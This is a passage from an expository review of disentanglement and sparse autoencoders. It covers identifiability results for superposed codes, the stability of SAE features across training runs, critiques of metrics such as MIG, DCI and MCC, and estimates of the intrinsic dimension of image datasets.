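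In the other example, three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. The true values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produce the same code as (0.4, 0.2, 0), so a sparse solver that allowed only non-negative values would report the two strongest features at reduced strength. The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), missing the second feature because its encoder works in one step. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss function to dimensions that carry many features.

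Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove a more favourable theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They model each activation as a sparse, non-negative mixture of n directions, where n may exceed m, and show that their training algorithm finds all the directions under certain conditions. The algorithm adjusts each entry's constant during training to control how often that entry is active. The two results are compatible because both depend on sparsity. They also concern different things, since an SAE may learn the right directions and still misjudge the values when several features are active together.

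### When can a trained network's code be decoded?

These results assume a linear, superposed code. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when training would produce such a code from data that depend non-linearly on the factors. They study classifiers, which learn from labels. An unknown invertible function turns n factors into an input, an encoder turns the input into m activations, and a linear readout predicts the label. They assume that the true log-odds between any two labels are linear in the factors.

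The effective dimension, n′, is the number of independent directions in factor space that affect the label probabilities. For example, if the label for a picture of the ball depended only on x + y, n would be 2 and n′ would be 1.

Zhou and Klindt consider two ways of generating the data. In the generative setting, the label comes first, as when a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. Given the label, each factor is non-negative and follows an exponential distribution, independently of the others:

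p(**z**|y) = Πᵢ λᵢ(y) exp(−λᵢ(y) zᵢ)

The rates λᵢ depend on the label, but their product is the same for every label, so when we take logarithms and compare two labels, only terms linear in the factors remain. The setting also assumes that every factor direction affects the labels, so n′ = n.

In the discriminative setting, the factors come first and determine the label probabilities, as when someone looks at a picture and names what is in it. The labels depend on the factors only through a compressed measurement A\***z**, which has n′ numbers, where n′ can be much smaller than n.

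### Enough width for the task

If m is at least n′, every encoder that minimises the loss is linear in the factors, except for a component that the readout ignores. The loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the predicted and true log-odds must match for every pair of labels. Since the predicted log-odds are linear in the activations and the true log-odds are linear in the factors, the component that the readout uses must equal A**z** for some matrix A.

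Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is generally non-linear when m is less than n′. A linear encoder would have to ignore some direction in factor space that changes the label probabilities, and a small non-linear adjustment would lower the loss. Non-linearity alone wouldn't prevent recovery, but the proof also assumes that the factors fill a region of n-dimensional space, and the Borsuk–Ulam theorem rules out recovery in that case. Strictly k-sparse factors don't fill such a region, so the non-linearity result doesn't cover them.

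Linear recovery does not determine the axes. In the generative setting, three further requirements determine them, so that each neuron carries exactly one factor: exact capacity (m = n = n′), non-negative activations, and the lowest average squared activity for a fixed amount of variation within each class.

Mixing factors uses more energy, as in the argument of Whittington and colleagues, but here the factors themselves are non-negative. Suppose there is a single class, and z₁ and z₂ are independent exponential factors, each with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that carries z₁ has an average squared activity of 2. A neuron that carries (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a larger mean, so its average squared activity is 3.

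The discriminative setting allows superposition. If the factors are k-sparse, A\* meets the spark condition, and m is at least n′, then the learned matrix A has the same null space as A\*. A therefore meets the spark condition too, and only one k-sparse factor vector fits each code.

The number of factors, n, can therefore exceed the width m, but neither the effective dimension n′ nor 2k can. The limit on 2k comes from the spark condition, which needs at least 2k dimensions. In the generative setting, n′ equals n, so the number of factors can't exceed the width.

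Zhou and Klindt's sparse setting is narrower than superposition as Elhage and colleagues describe it. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks have to rebuild every feature through a layer with fewer dimensions than the task needs. In Zhou and Klindt's setting, the labels have already compressed the factors, and the layer is wide enough to predict the labels. Their guarantee doesn't extend to a layer that is too narrow for its task.

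### The experiments

To test the threshold, Zhou and Klindt fixed n and n′ at 8 and trained encoders with widths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on three distributions of factors. At widths below 8, a non-linear encoder always matched the true label probabilities better than a linear one. At widths of 8 and 10, both matched them almost perfectly.

The sparse test used 16 factors, an effective dimension of 8 and a width of 8, with one, two or three factors active at a time. As training reached the lowest loss, the learned matrix came to ignore the same directions as the true one. Three decoders then tried to recover the factors:

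| Decoder | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | examples with known factors | explains about half the variance (n′/n = 8/16) |
| Lasso | sparsity, in a supervised test | explains nearly all the variance for k = 1, 2 and 3 |
| Dictionary learning | sparsity and the codes alone | average correlation of about 0.86 with the true factors at k = 1, and lower as k rises |

The difference between the last two rows shows how much worse recovery is when the directions are unknown. Perfect recovery is theoretically possible at k = 1, so the 0.86 reflects the algorithm's limits rather than a lack of information in the code.

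Zhou and Klindt present this as explaining why SAEs work, but they tested it with classical dictionary learning, not an SAE. The encoder was also linear and received the factors directly, so the test doesn't show that a deep network would find this code from images.

The test of axis alignment used five factors and 100 classes, with an unknown non-linear function between the factors and the input. All the networks recovered the factors up to a linear map, but in the main comparison only those that had non-negative outputs and were trained on sparse, non-negative factors aligned the factors with the axes. Even these networks did so slowly. Only three of ten runs reached a correlation of 0.9 within a million updates, although all ten did with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

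With weight decay, a network whose outputs could be negative also scored 0.97, so non-negative activations aren't strictly necessary in practice. Non-negative factors mattered much more, since giving each factor a random sign reduced the score to 0.05.

### Do different networks share the same units?

If two networks each recover the true factors, a unit that carries one factor in the first should have a counterpart in the second. Zhou and Klindt looked for such counterparts in real systems, where nobody knows the true factors. They scored each unit on how selectively it responded, then found its highest correlation with any unit in the other network. More selective units had closer counterparts in all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models. The pattern was weaker in three small language models.

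They also compared recordings from two macaques that saw the same 3,200 pictures, using 58 neurons from one and 110 from the other. The correlations between selectivity and similarity were 0.16 and 0.14 in the two directions, with p-values of 0.10 and 0.31, so neither was significant. Even the clearer results for vision models are indirect evidence, since networks could share selective units for other reasons, such as similar training images.

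Superposition can hide features that two networks share. In the toy experiments of *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, which used 64 features, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights stored the same features in different combinations of neurons. Comparing SAE features instead of neurons made the networks look much more alike at widths of 16 and 32. At a width of 8 the similarity fell, perhaps because the two networks had stored largely different features.

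### Do two training runs find the same features?

For language models, researchers can't compare an SAE's features with the true ones, but they can train the SAE twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for SAEs with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty were more consistent than those with TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to break up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

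Features that don't reappear across runs may matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model where groups of true features occupied a low-dimensional subspace, every run recovered the same subspace but different directions within it. This is the rotation problem again, inside the SAE, and a larger SAE doesn't solve it if nothing in the data favors one set of axes within the subspace over another.

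Directions and codes can also be unstable separately. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while marking different features as active. In the example of the six directions in a plane, if several pairs of directions can reconstruct the same point, the encoder can choose any of them. They also prove that stability approximately returns if reconstruction is good, the combinations of active features are varied enough, and the features active in any two examples, taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions.

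The experiments tested three changes to a TopK SAE, each added to the one before: allowing negative activations, penalising overlap between features that are likely to interact, and running the encoder for five steps instead of one. The synthetic data had 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The real data were activations of the same width from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The table shows how well two training runs agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

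| Model | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active features | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The synthetic factors could be negative, so a TopK SAE would have needed two features for each, which partly explains its poor scores. The jump in the last row shows that the one-step encoder was the main remaining obstacle. Even before that change, a slower solver using the learned directions had a self-agreement score of about 0.91.

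On Pythia, the five-step encoder reconstructed the activations best but was the least consistent. Nelson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the difficulty of training it. Another possibility is that real activations don't come from a fixed list of sparse factors, in which case better reconstruction needn't lead to a single set of factors.

### Recovering only what changes

Pairs of examples can make individual factors easier to recover, as they do for pictures. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. In their example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ in only three.

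If a language model stores concepts linearly, subtracting one text's activations from another's removes every concept the two texts share. One method trains a linear autoencoder on these differences and limits the average total size of the entries in its code. Without that limit, the autoencoder would recover the concept changes only up to a linear map. Mixing concepts generally makes the codes less sparse, so the sparsest solution gives each concept its own coordinate, up to order and scale.

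As with pictures, the changes must vary enough from pair to pair. For any given concept, every other concept must change in at least one pair where the given one stays fixed.

The total number of concepts can exceed the width of the activations, but the concepts that change in at least one pair must have linearly independent directions, so their number cannot exceed that width. Activations with about a thousand dimensions still allow up to about a thousand such concepts. The method thus avoids superposition among the concepts it recovers by choosing data in which the others do not change. The theory also assumes a code with exactly one coordinate per changing concept, although in practice Joshi and colleagues found that recovery remained reasonable when the code was wider.

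### Pushing features apart

Even when we know the directions, overlap makes it hard to change one feature without disturbing others. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, add a penalty to the SAE's loss:

|**ĥ** − **h**| / |**h**| + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ (**d**ᵢ·**d**ⱼ)²

where **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i. They prove that the average side effect of changing one feature is bounded by an expression that grows with the mean squared overlap between directions.

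They applied the penalty to an SAE with 65,536 features in the middle of the language model Gemma 2 2B, then fine-tuned the model to work with the SAE in place. The overlaps fell as λ rose, while accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed about the same. In one demonstration, they replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer, 624.

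The penalty can't make all the feature directions orthogonal, because there are more features than the 2,304 dimensions at that layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each feature's squared overlaps with all the others must total at least 27 on average. Training can only spread this overlap across many pairs, so that any two features interfere very little. The experiment shows that a network can work with nearly orthogonal features, but because the model adapts to the SAE, it doesn't show that the original network stored its features that way.

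### Splitting, merging and the size of the dictionary

M affects which features an SAE finds. If M is too small, the SAE omits or merges some factors. A larger M can add the missing factors, but it may also split existing features into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found a single feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder and several more specific ones in the larger autoencoders.

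Splitting can happen even when there is only one factor. Suppose a layer represents hue as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE can activate only one feature at a time. With 12 evenly spaced directions, the largest reconstruction error is 0.26, and with 36 it is 0.09. A larger dictionary always fits better, so the SAE splits hue into more features as the dictionary grows, although the layer holds just one factor in two dimensions.

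An SAE can also learn composed features, which stand for common combinations. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "French" and "lawyer". A text about a French lawyer activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them would need a strength of only 1.41, which lowers the penalty. With TopK, it would also use one of the k places instead of two. Covering every combination of 20 nationalities and 50 occupations takes 1,000 features instead of 70, so a large dictionary has more room for composed features.

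This is consistent with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which applies only to dictionaries of the true size. If "French" and "lawyer" always appeared together, the data would also contain no evidence that they were separate factors.

### Making the latent space wide from the start

An SAE expands a code that another network has already compressed, whereas a VAE with a sparse prior has many latents from the start and leaves most of them inactive for any one picture. The usual prior is spike-and-slab, under which each latent is exactly zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise follows a unit Gaussian. Francesco Tonolini and colleagues used it in *Variational Sparse Coding* (2019). *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* describes a softer version that replaces the exact zero with a narrow Gaussian.

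For each latent, the encoder outputs a probability qⱼ of being active as well as a mean and a standard deviation. The KL term becomes

Σⱼ [qⱼ · ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1) + qⱼ ln(qⱼ/p) + (1 − qⱼ) ln((1 − qⱼ)/(1 − p))]

With p = 0.01, switching a latent on adds about 4.6 nats, plus the usual amount for its value, while leaving it off adds only 0.01. A model with 1,000 latents that matched the prior would use about ten per picture. Inactive latents are exactly zero, so they add no noise to the decoder's input, whereas an unused latent in an ordinary VAE still varies at random.

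This prior also helps distinguish the factors from rotated versions of them, because it isn't rotationally symmetric. If we rotated two latents by 45 degrees, a single active factor would activate both, adding about 9.2 nats instead of 4.6. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues doesn't strictly apply, since it requires factors with a probability density, and a factor that is often exactly zero has none. But this doesn't prove that the factors can be recovered, and a flexible decoder could still support other sparse codes.

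A sparse-prior VAE needs at least as many latents as factors to give each factor its own axis, but it can have thousands of both as long as few are active at once. Unlike an SAE's axes, its axes are part of the model itself. However, it has to learn this wide code while learning to reconstruct the images, and the user has to choose the number of latents and usually p in advance.

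## How is disentanglement measured when factors and dimensions differ in number?

Claims that a code is disentangled usually rest on a numerical score that compares the code with known factors. Researchers designed most of these scores for a handful of factors and at least as many latents. Rotating a code lowers some of these scores but not others.

To calculate them by hand, suppose the ball can be in only four places, with x and y each either 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability.

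### The main scores

Chen and colleagues, who developed β-TCVAE, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it takes the information in the most informative latent and subtracts the information in the runner-up:

MIG = (1/n) Σₖ [I(h₍₁₎; zₖ) − I(h₍₂₎; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

Here h₍₁₎ and h₍₂₎ are the two most informative latents for factor zₖ, and dividing by the factor's entropy H(zₖ) makes the highest possible score 1. In the code (x, y), one latent determines x and the other gives no information about it, so the gap is 1. In the rotated code (x + y, x − y), each latent gives half a bit of information about x, so the gap is 0. A sum of 0 or 2 determines x, but a sum of 1, which occurs half the time, leaves both values of x equally likely.

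DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced in 2018. They use a probe, a model trained to predict each factor from the code. Let Rⱼₖ be latent j's share of the importance in predicting factor k, so that the shares for each factor add up to 1. Then

Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ Pⱼₖ logₙ Pⱼₖ, where Pⱼₖ = Rⱼₖ / Σᵢ Rⱼᵢ

Cₖ = 1 + Σⱼ Rⱼₖ logₘ Rⱼₖ

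Disentanglement, Dⱼ, is 1 if latent j helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness, Cₖ, is 1 if a single latent is enough to predict factor k. The overall scores are averages, with D weighted by each latent's importance. Informativeness, I, is 1 minus the probe's error. In the rotated code, both latents matter equally for each factor, so every share is ½ and D and C are both 0, while I is 1.

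The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), as *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes it, pairs latents with factors one to one to maximize their total absolute correlation, then averages the absolute correlations over the pairs. Each latent in the rotated code has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71. Linear R² is the share of each factor's variance that the best linear readout explains, averaged over the factors. It is 1 for both codes.

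The table also includes the lamp code, with the lamp on in 1 in 100 pictures, and a code that stores both positions in one latent and leaves the other unused. The DCI scores are for a linear probe.

| Score | (x, y) | (x + y, x − y) | (x + 2s, y + 2s) | (2x + y, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
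| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Linear R² | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The packed code has a perfect MIG although both factors share one latent. MIG compares latents separately for each factor, so sharing a latent doesn't lower it. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that, in practice, a large β gathered all the factors of simple data into one latent and MIG rose. The paper excluded such cases from its experiments.

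Superposition doesn't help a linear readout when the factors are uncorrelated, so the lamp code's R² is only m/n, or 0.67. A threshold rule can still recover the lamp from this code. Nothing can recover it from a code that keeps only x and y, yet that code also scores 0.67, so linear R² can't distinguish superposition from omission. MCC can't distinguish them here either, because it pairs the two coordinates with x and y and leaves the lamp out of the average.

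Two older scores are less strict about axes. Higgins and colleagues held one factor fixed across pairs of pictures and trained a linear classifier to identify that factor from the differences between codes. Kim and Mnih instead identified the factor from the latent that varies least while the factor is fixed. Chen and colleagues report that only the second score detects axis alignment. But if the factors vary equally, a code rotated by 20 degrees would get a perfect score on both, because fixing x mainly reduces variation in one latent and fixing y mainly reduces it in the other.

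### How easily a probe can use the code

Informativeness depends on how powerful the probe is. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, therefore added explicitness, E. They plot the probe's error against its capacity, measure the area between this curve and a horizontal line at its lowest error, and subtract the scaled area from 1. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line to its best value.

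If the smallest probe is linear, the rotated code has I = E = 1. The lamp code has I = 1 once the probe is powerful enough, but its E is below 1 because a linear probe can't recover everything. A low E doesn't prove superposition, though, because a curved code with plenty of dimensions can also need a non-linear probe.

Eastwood and colleagues connect the scores to the two grades of identifiability. When there are as many latents as factors and the measure of importance is suitable, D = C = I = 1 means that the code identifies each factor up to order and an invertible change of scale. If I = E = 1, the code identifies the factors at least up to a linear map.

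On MPI3D, which has seven factors, a β-VAE scored much higher than an ordinary VAE on alignment (D of 0.46 against 0.15) but almost the same on ease of use (E of 0.74 against 0.71). The two properties are therefore separate. Ease of use also depends on the probe. A linear mixture of the true factors had an E of 1.0 with neural-network probes but 0.72 with random forests, which split on one coordinate at a time.

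Eastwood and colleagues found that E predicted performance on 14 simple tasks much better than D or C did, with a correlation of 0.96 for linear models. However, half of those tasks involved predicting linear mixtures of the factors, which is close to what E measures.

Plain autoencoders trained on MPI3D had informativeness scores of 0.75 with five latents, 0.92 with seven and 0.99 with ten. The five-latent model is a rare test of a code with fewer latents than factors. Its score shows that the code lost information, but not whether it dropped some factors or kept part of every factor.

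### Testing the scores themselves

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on codes that they constructed directly from known factors. No network had to learn anything, so any misleading result came from the score. They used these codes:

- **As many dimensions as factors:** each factor rescaled, each factor passed through an invertible curve, or all the factors linearly mixed.
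- **Fewer dimensions than factors:** some factors kept perfectly and the rest dropped.
- **More dimensions than factors:** several copies of each factor, curved copies plus extra coordinates that mix factors, linear mixtures, or each factor spread over its own group of coordinates.
- **Pure noise:** random numbers unrelated to the factors.

They wanted a score to have four properties:

1. Correlations between the factors don't affect it.
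2. It is 1 if the code recovers every factor that can vary independently, and lower if any is missing.
3. Extra dimensions don't change it if the code identifies the same factors equally well.
4. It is close to 0 for noise.

No score had all four, and MCC had none. Yet MCC was the most common choice in their review of 62 papers on causal representation learning and non-linear ICA, appearing in 25. R² appeared in nine and DCI in two.

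Correlated factors can make a mixed code look aligned. For example, the MCC of (x + y/2, x/2 + y) is 0.89 when x and y are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues saw values up to 0.97 for mixed codes. But correlation can also lower the MCC. For (x + y, x − y), the MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, so Joshi and colleagues' statement that the MCC of a mixed code approaches 1 at extreme correlations isn't true of every mixture.

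MIG, by contrast, can be low even for a perfect code. It fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose to 0.99, because each latent then also carries information about the other factors. DCI disentanglement was close to zero for all but the mildest linear mixtures, so it barely distinguished a mixed code from a useless one.

Joshi and colleagues measure mixing by the condition number of the matrix, and say that a value of 1 means no mixing. But every pure rotation has a condition number of 1, even one of 45 degrees, so their scale doesn't measure how far a code is rotated from its axes.

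### Missing factors and spare dimensions

When the code kept only one of ten independent factors, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) stayed at 1.0 because it averages only over matched pairs, and the other nine factors were unmatched. R² fell to roughly 0.1, which is m/n, the fraction of factors the code kept.

The paper is inconsistent about DCI disentanglement (D). According to its summary and a proof, D stays perfect when nine of the ten factors are missing, but its plot shows D falling steadily. Normalisation probably explains the difference. The proof gives a missing factor zero importance in every latent, so the factor can't affect D. Under the definition of Eastwood and colleagues, each factor's shares of importance across the latents add up to 1, even if the probe can't predict the factor. The one remaining latent then has the full share for all ten factors, so D is 0.

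Dropping a factor from a representation loses no information if the remaining factors determine it. R² and D both stayed near 1 when the missing factor was the cube of another. When it depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, every score fell as if the information had been lost. A probe that can multiply could recover the voltage, so this may be a weakness of the probes used and not of R² itself.

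Having more dimensions than factors causes different errors. If each factor has its own group of coordinates, such as its sine and cosine, no single coordinate matches it well. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to 0.65 with ten, although a decoder could still recover every factor. D scored these codes correctly.

But D rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 for linearly mixed codes as the number of dimensions per factor grew from 1.5 to 10, probably because some mixtures resemble a single factor by chance. With five random mixtures of five factors, the mixture that best matches a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with it. With 50 mixtures, the correlation is about 0.9, which is high enough for a probe to rely on that coordinate.

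Joshi and colleagues call these codes "linear superposition", but the codes have more dimensions than factors, so they are mixed codes without superposition as Elhage and colleagues define it. The only constructed codes with fewer dimensions than factors drop some factors and keep the rest perfectly. The study therefore does not test a code like the lamp code, which packs every factor into overlapping directions.

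Noise is a problem when there are few samples. With half as many dimensions as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83, because the matching picks out the largest chance correlations. For N samples, Joshi and colleagues estimate that noise scores at least about

√(2 ln m / N)

This gives only 0.48 in the same case. They attribute the difference to the small sample, though it seems large for that.

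They advise against trusting MCC when m/N, the ratio of dimensions to samples, exceeds 0.1. By their formula, the number of samples seems to matter more than the ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, the estimated MCC for noise is 0.21 with ten dimensions and 100 samples, but 0.02 with 4,096 dimensions and 40,960 samples. They also suggest reporting the score of a random code of the same size, which works in either case. R² stayed near zero for noise because it is computed from predictions on held-out samples.

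### Scoring directions instead of coordinates

If features outnumber dimensions, one-to-one matching with the layer's coordinates can't include every feature. Research on SAEs gets around this by comparing directions. In synthetic data with known feature directions **w**ᵢ, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs them one to one with the SAE's directions **d**ⱼ and defines

MCC = (1/min(M, n)) Σ |**d**ⱼ·**w**ᵢ|

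where the sum covers the matched pairs and M is the number of SAE features. Its main test has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

Missing features still don't lower this score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes an ideal SAE with 4,096 of the true directions, which scores 1.0 although it lacks three quarters of the features.

An SAE can also learn the correct directions but activate its features on the wrong inputs, so a second score compares when each SAE feature is active with when its best-matching true feature is active. Shi and colleagues note that the two scores peak at different levels of sparsity, so tuning an SAE for one can make the other worse.

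Good reconstruction does not reliably indicate a good result on either score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of two data settings. The test is demanding because about 20 features are active at a time, so the compressed-sensing estimate of the number of dimensions needed, k ln(n/k), is already about 100 before any constant multiplier.

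For language models, researchers have to rely on indirect scores, and Chanin audited six of them for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two of the scores measure the effect of removing selected features. When the test removed many features at once, these two got worse as the SAEs trained. The most reliable score came from sparse probes on 113 datasets, but even that score did not distinguish similar SAEs well.

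### Four concepts in a language model

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the older scores to language models. They generated simple sentences with four labelled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They compared supervised probes with several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, two small language models. In some training sets, they made positive sentiment and the science domain occur together more often.

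Their version of MCC finds the best feature for each concept without requiring one-to-one pairs. They chose each feature on the training sentences and measured its correlation with the concept on 1,007 test sentences, which avoids most of the inflation from chance matches. Probes scored well above the SAEs until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. TopK SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of texts, were generally the best of the unsupervised methods.

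Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for all the SAEs, but completeness was low. Most features were useful for predicting only one concept, while each concept was spread over many features. A sparse probe generally needed about ten features before its performance levelled off. With ReLU SAEs, performance was still improving at 50 features, perhaps because these SAEs were not very sparse, with about half of their features active at once.

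Completeness (C) is hard to compare between codes of different widths. If a probe relies equally on ten latents to predict a factor, C is 0.23 in a code with 20 latents but 0.75 in one with 10,000. A low C in a very wide SAE would therefore suggest that the probe relies on many more than ten latents.

The high disentanglement score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only the four labelled concepts. A feature that responded to past tense and a hundred unlabelled properties could still have D = 1. The labels cover very little of what varies in a language model, unlike in a picture dataset with five factors, where they cover nearly everything.

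Mueller and colleagues also conclude from the high I and E that each SAE identifies the concepts up to a linear map. But with thousands of features and four concepts, these scores show only that the concepts can be read out linearly. Eastwood and colleagues' theorem about individual factors also assumes equal numbers of factors and dimensions.

Mueller and colleagues steered the models to test whether the features could control the concepts separately. They set the best feature for a concept to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. The intended concept usually became more likely, but so did unrelated ones. They define selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the SAEs they tested.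 Each concept value, such as past tense, has eight unrelated values on average, so the log-odds of a typical unrelated value changed about 15% to 50% as much as those of the intended one.

Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² ≥ 0.98). The side effects therefore came from the individual features, not from interactions between them. Superposition could cause this if the feature directions overlap, but the model could also be using one feature for several purposes. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may also push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

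## Does natural data have few factors or many?

Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind natural photographs or ordinary text, so researchers estimate the number indirectly. The estimates are usually in the tens or hundreds in studies of photographs and in the millions in studies of language models.

### The dimension of image data

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to describe how its examples vary locally. If a few continuous factors determine every picture, the pictures form a curved surface inside the much larger space of pixel values, normally with one dimension per factor. The pictures of the ball form a two-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

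One way to estimate the dimension is to see how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance from a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional surface, and eight times as many in three dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied an older formula that uses this idea. The estimate around one picture is

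(q − 1) / Σⱼ ln(T_q/Tⱼ)

where Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest picture, and the sum runs over the nearest q − 1. Pope and colleagues then averaged the inverses of these estimates over many pictures and inverted the result.

| Dataset | Estimate with q = 3 | Estimate with q = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 13 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of thing) | 13 | 26 |
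| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of thing) | 26 | 43 |

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, so even 43 dimensions is very few by comparison. To check the method, Pope and colleagues made pictures of one breed of dog using an image generator with 128 inputs, varying only ten of them. The estimates settled at around ten, as they should.

Ten dimensions is an easy test, though, because in higher dimensions no point has close neighbours. If 60,000 points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, the nearest one to the centre is typically about 0.33 away in 10 dimensions but 0.90 away in 100. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) explain in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* that this makes distance-based estimates too low. They also found that differences in overall amplitude, such as the contrast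 of a photograph, can distort the estimates even of a method that corrects for distance. On artificial data with 70 dimensions, that method gave an estimate of 22.8, which rose to 66.7 after they adjusted how it compares angles.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, estimate the dimension without using neighbours. They make many copies of a picture, add a little noise to each, and use a trained diffusion model to find the direction in which each copy should move to become more plausible. These directions point straight back to the surface of real pictures, so they are perpendicular to it. For a sheet in three-dimensional space, they would all lie along one line, which leaves two dimensions for the sheet. In general, the estimate is the number of pixel values minus the number of independent directions.

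They compared this method with the neighbour formula on pictures that they had built with a known number of free quantities:

| Pictures | True dimension | Neighbour formula | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 20 | 14–15 | 22 |
| Squares | 100 | 34–38 | 100 |
| Soft blobs | 100 | 35–40 | 98 |
| MNIST | unknown | 13–14 | 66–152, depending on the digit |

If a true dimension of 100 can give an estimate below 40, the estimate of 43 for ImageNet is probably much too low. The MNIST figures from the diffusion model may be too high, since Stanczuk and colleagues report the highest estimate they found for each digit. But they also trained autoencoders of different widths on MNIST, and reconstruction was still improving quickly at a width of 13 and levelled off only near their own estimate.

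Diffusion methods can also fail. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) tested several estimators on artificial data with 900 dimensions. When the data sat in a space of 1,024 dimensions, two neighbour-based methods were off by 825 and 891 on average, so they typically reported about 75 and 9. The diffusion method of Stanczuk and colleagues was off by only 60 in that space, but by 2,171 in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where it counted almost every direction as free. In a space of 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST picture, the Stanczuk method's average errors on three simple datasets were between 1 and 21. An estimate of around 100 for MNIST is therefore more believable than one of 13.

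Estimates of the number of factors in a dataset can disagree even when the factors are known. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applies eight methods to 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in lighting and in two aspects of camera position. The estimates for these three factors ranged from 3.5 to 25.7 dimensions.

A varied dataset may also have no single correct number of factors. Osada's own estimator, which was much more accurate on the artificial data, gave low values for photographs with plain backgrounds and high values for cluttered ones. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) similarly suggests that a single overall limit may not apply to real data.

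Natural photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. But even the lowest ImageNet estimate, 26, is well above the ten latents researchers usually use on disentanglement benchmarks.

### A few factors with large effects

There is also evidence that a few factors account for much of what we notice in a picture. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a β-VAE on faces and compared it with recordings from a macaque face patch, a region of the visual cortex that responds mainly to faces. Single neurons corresponded closely to single latents, which encoded factors such as age or gender, and the match was better than for several other models. The β-VAE could also reconstruct new faces from the signals of a handful of neurons.

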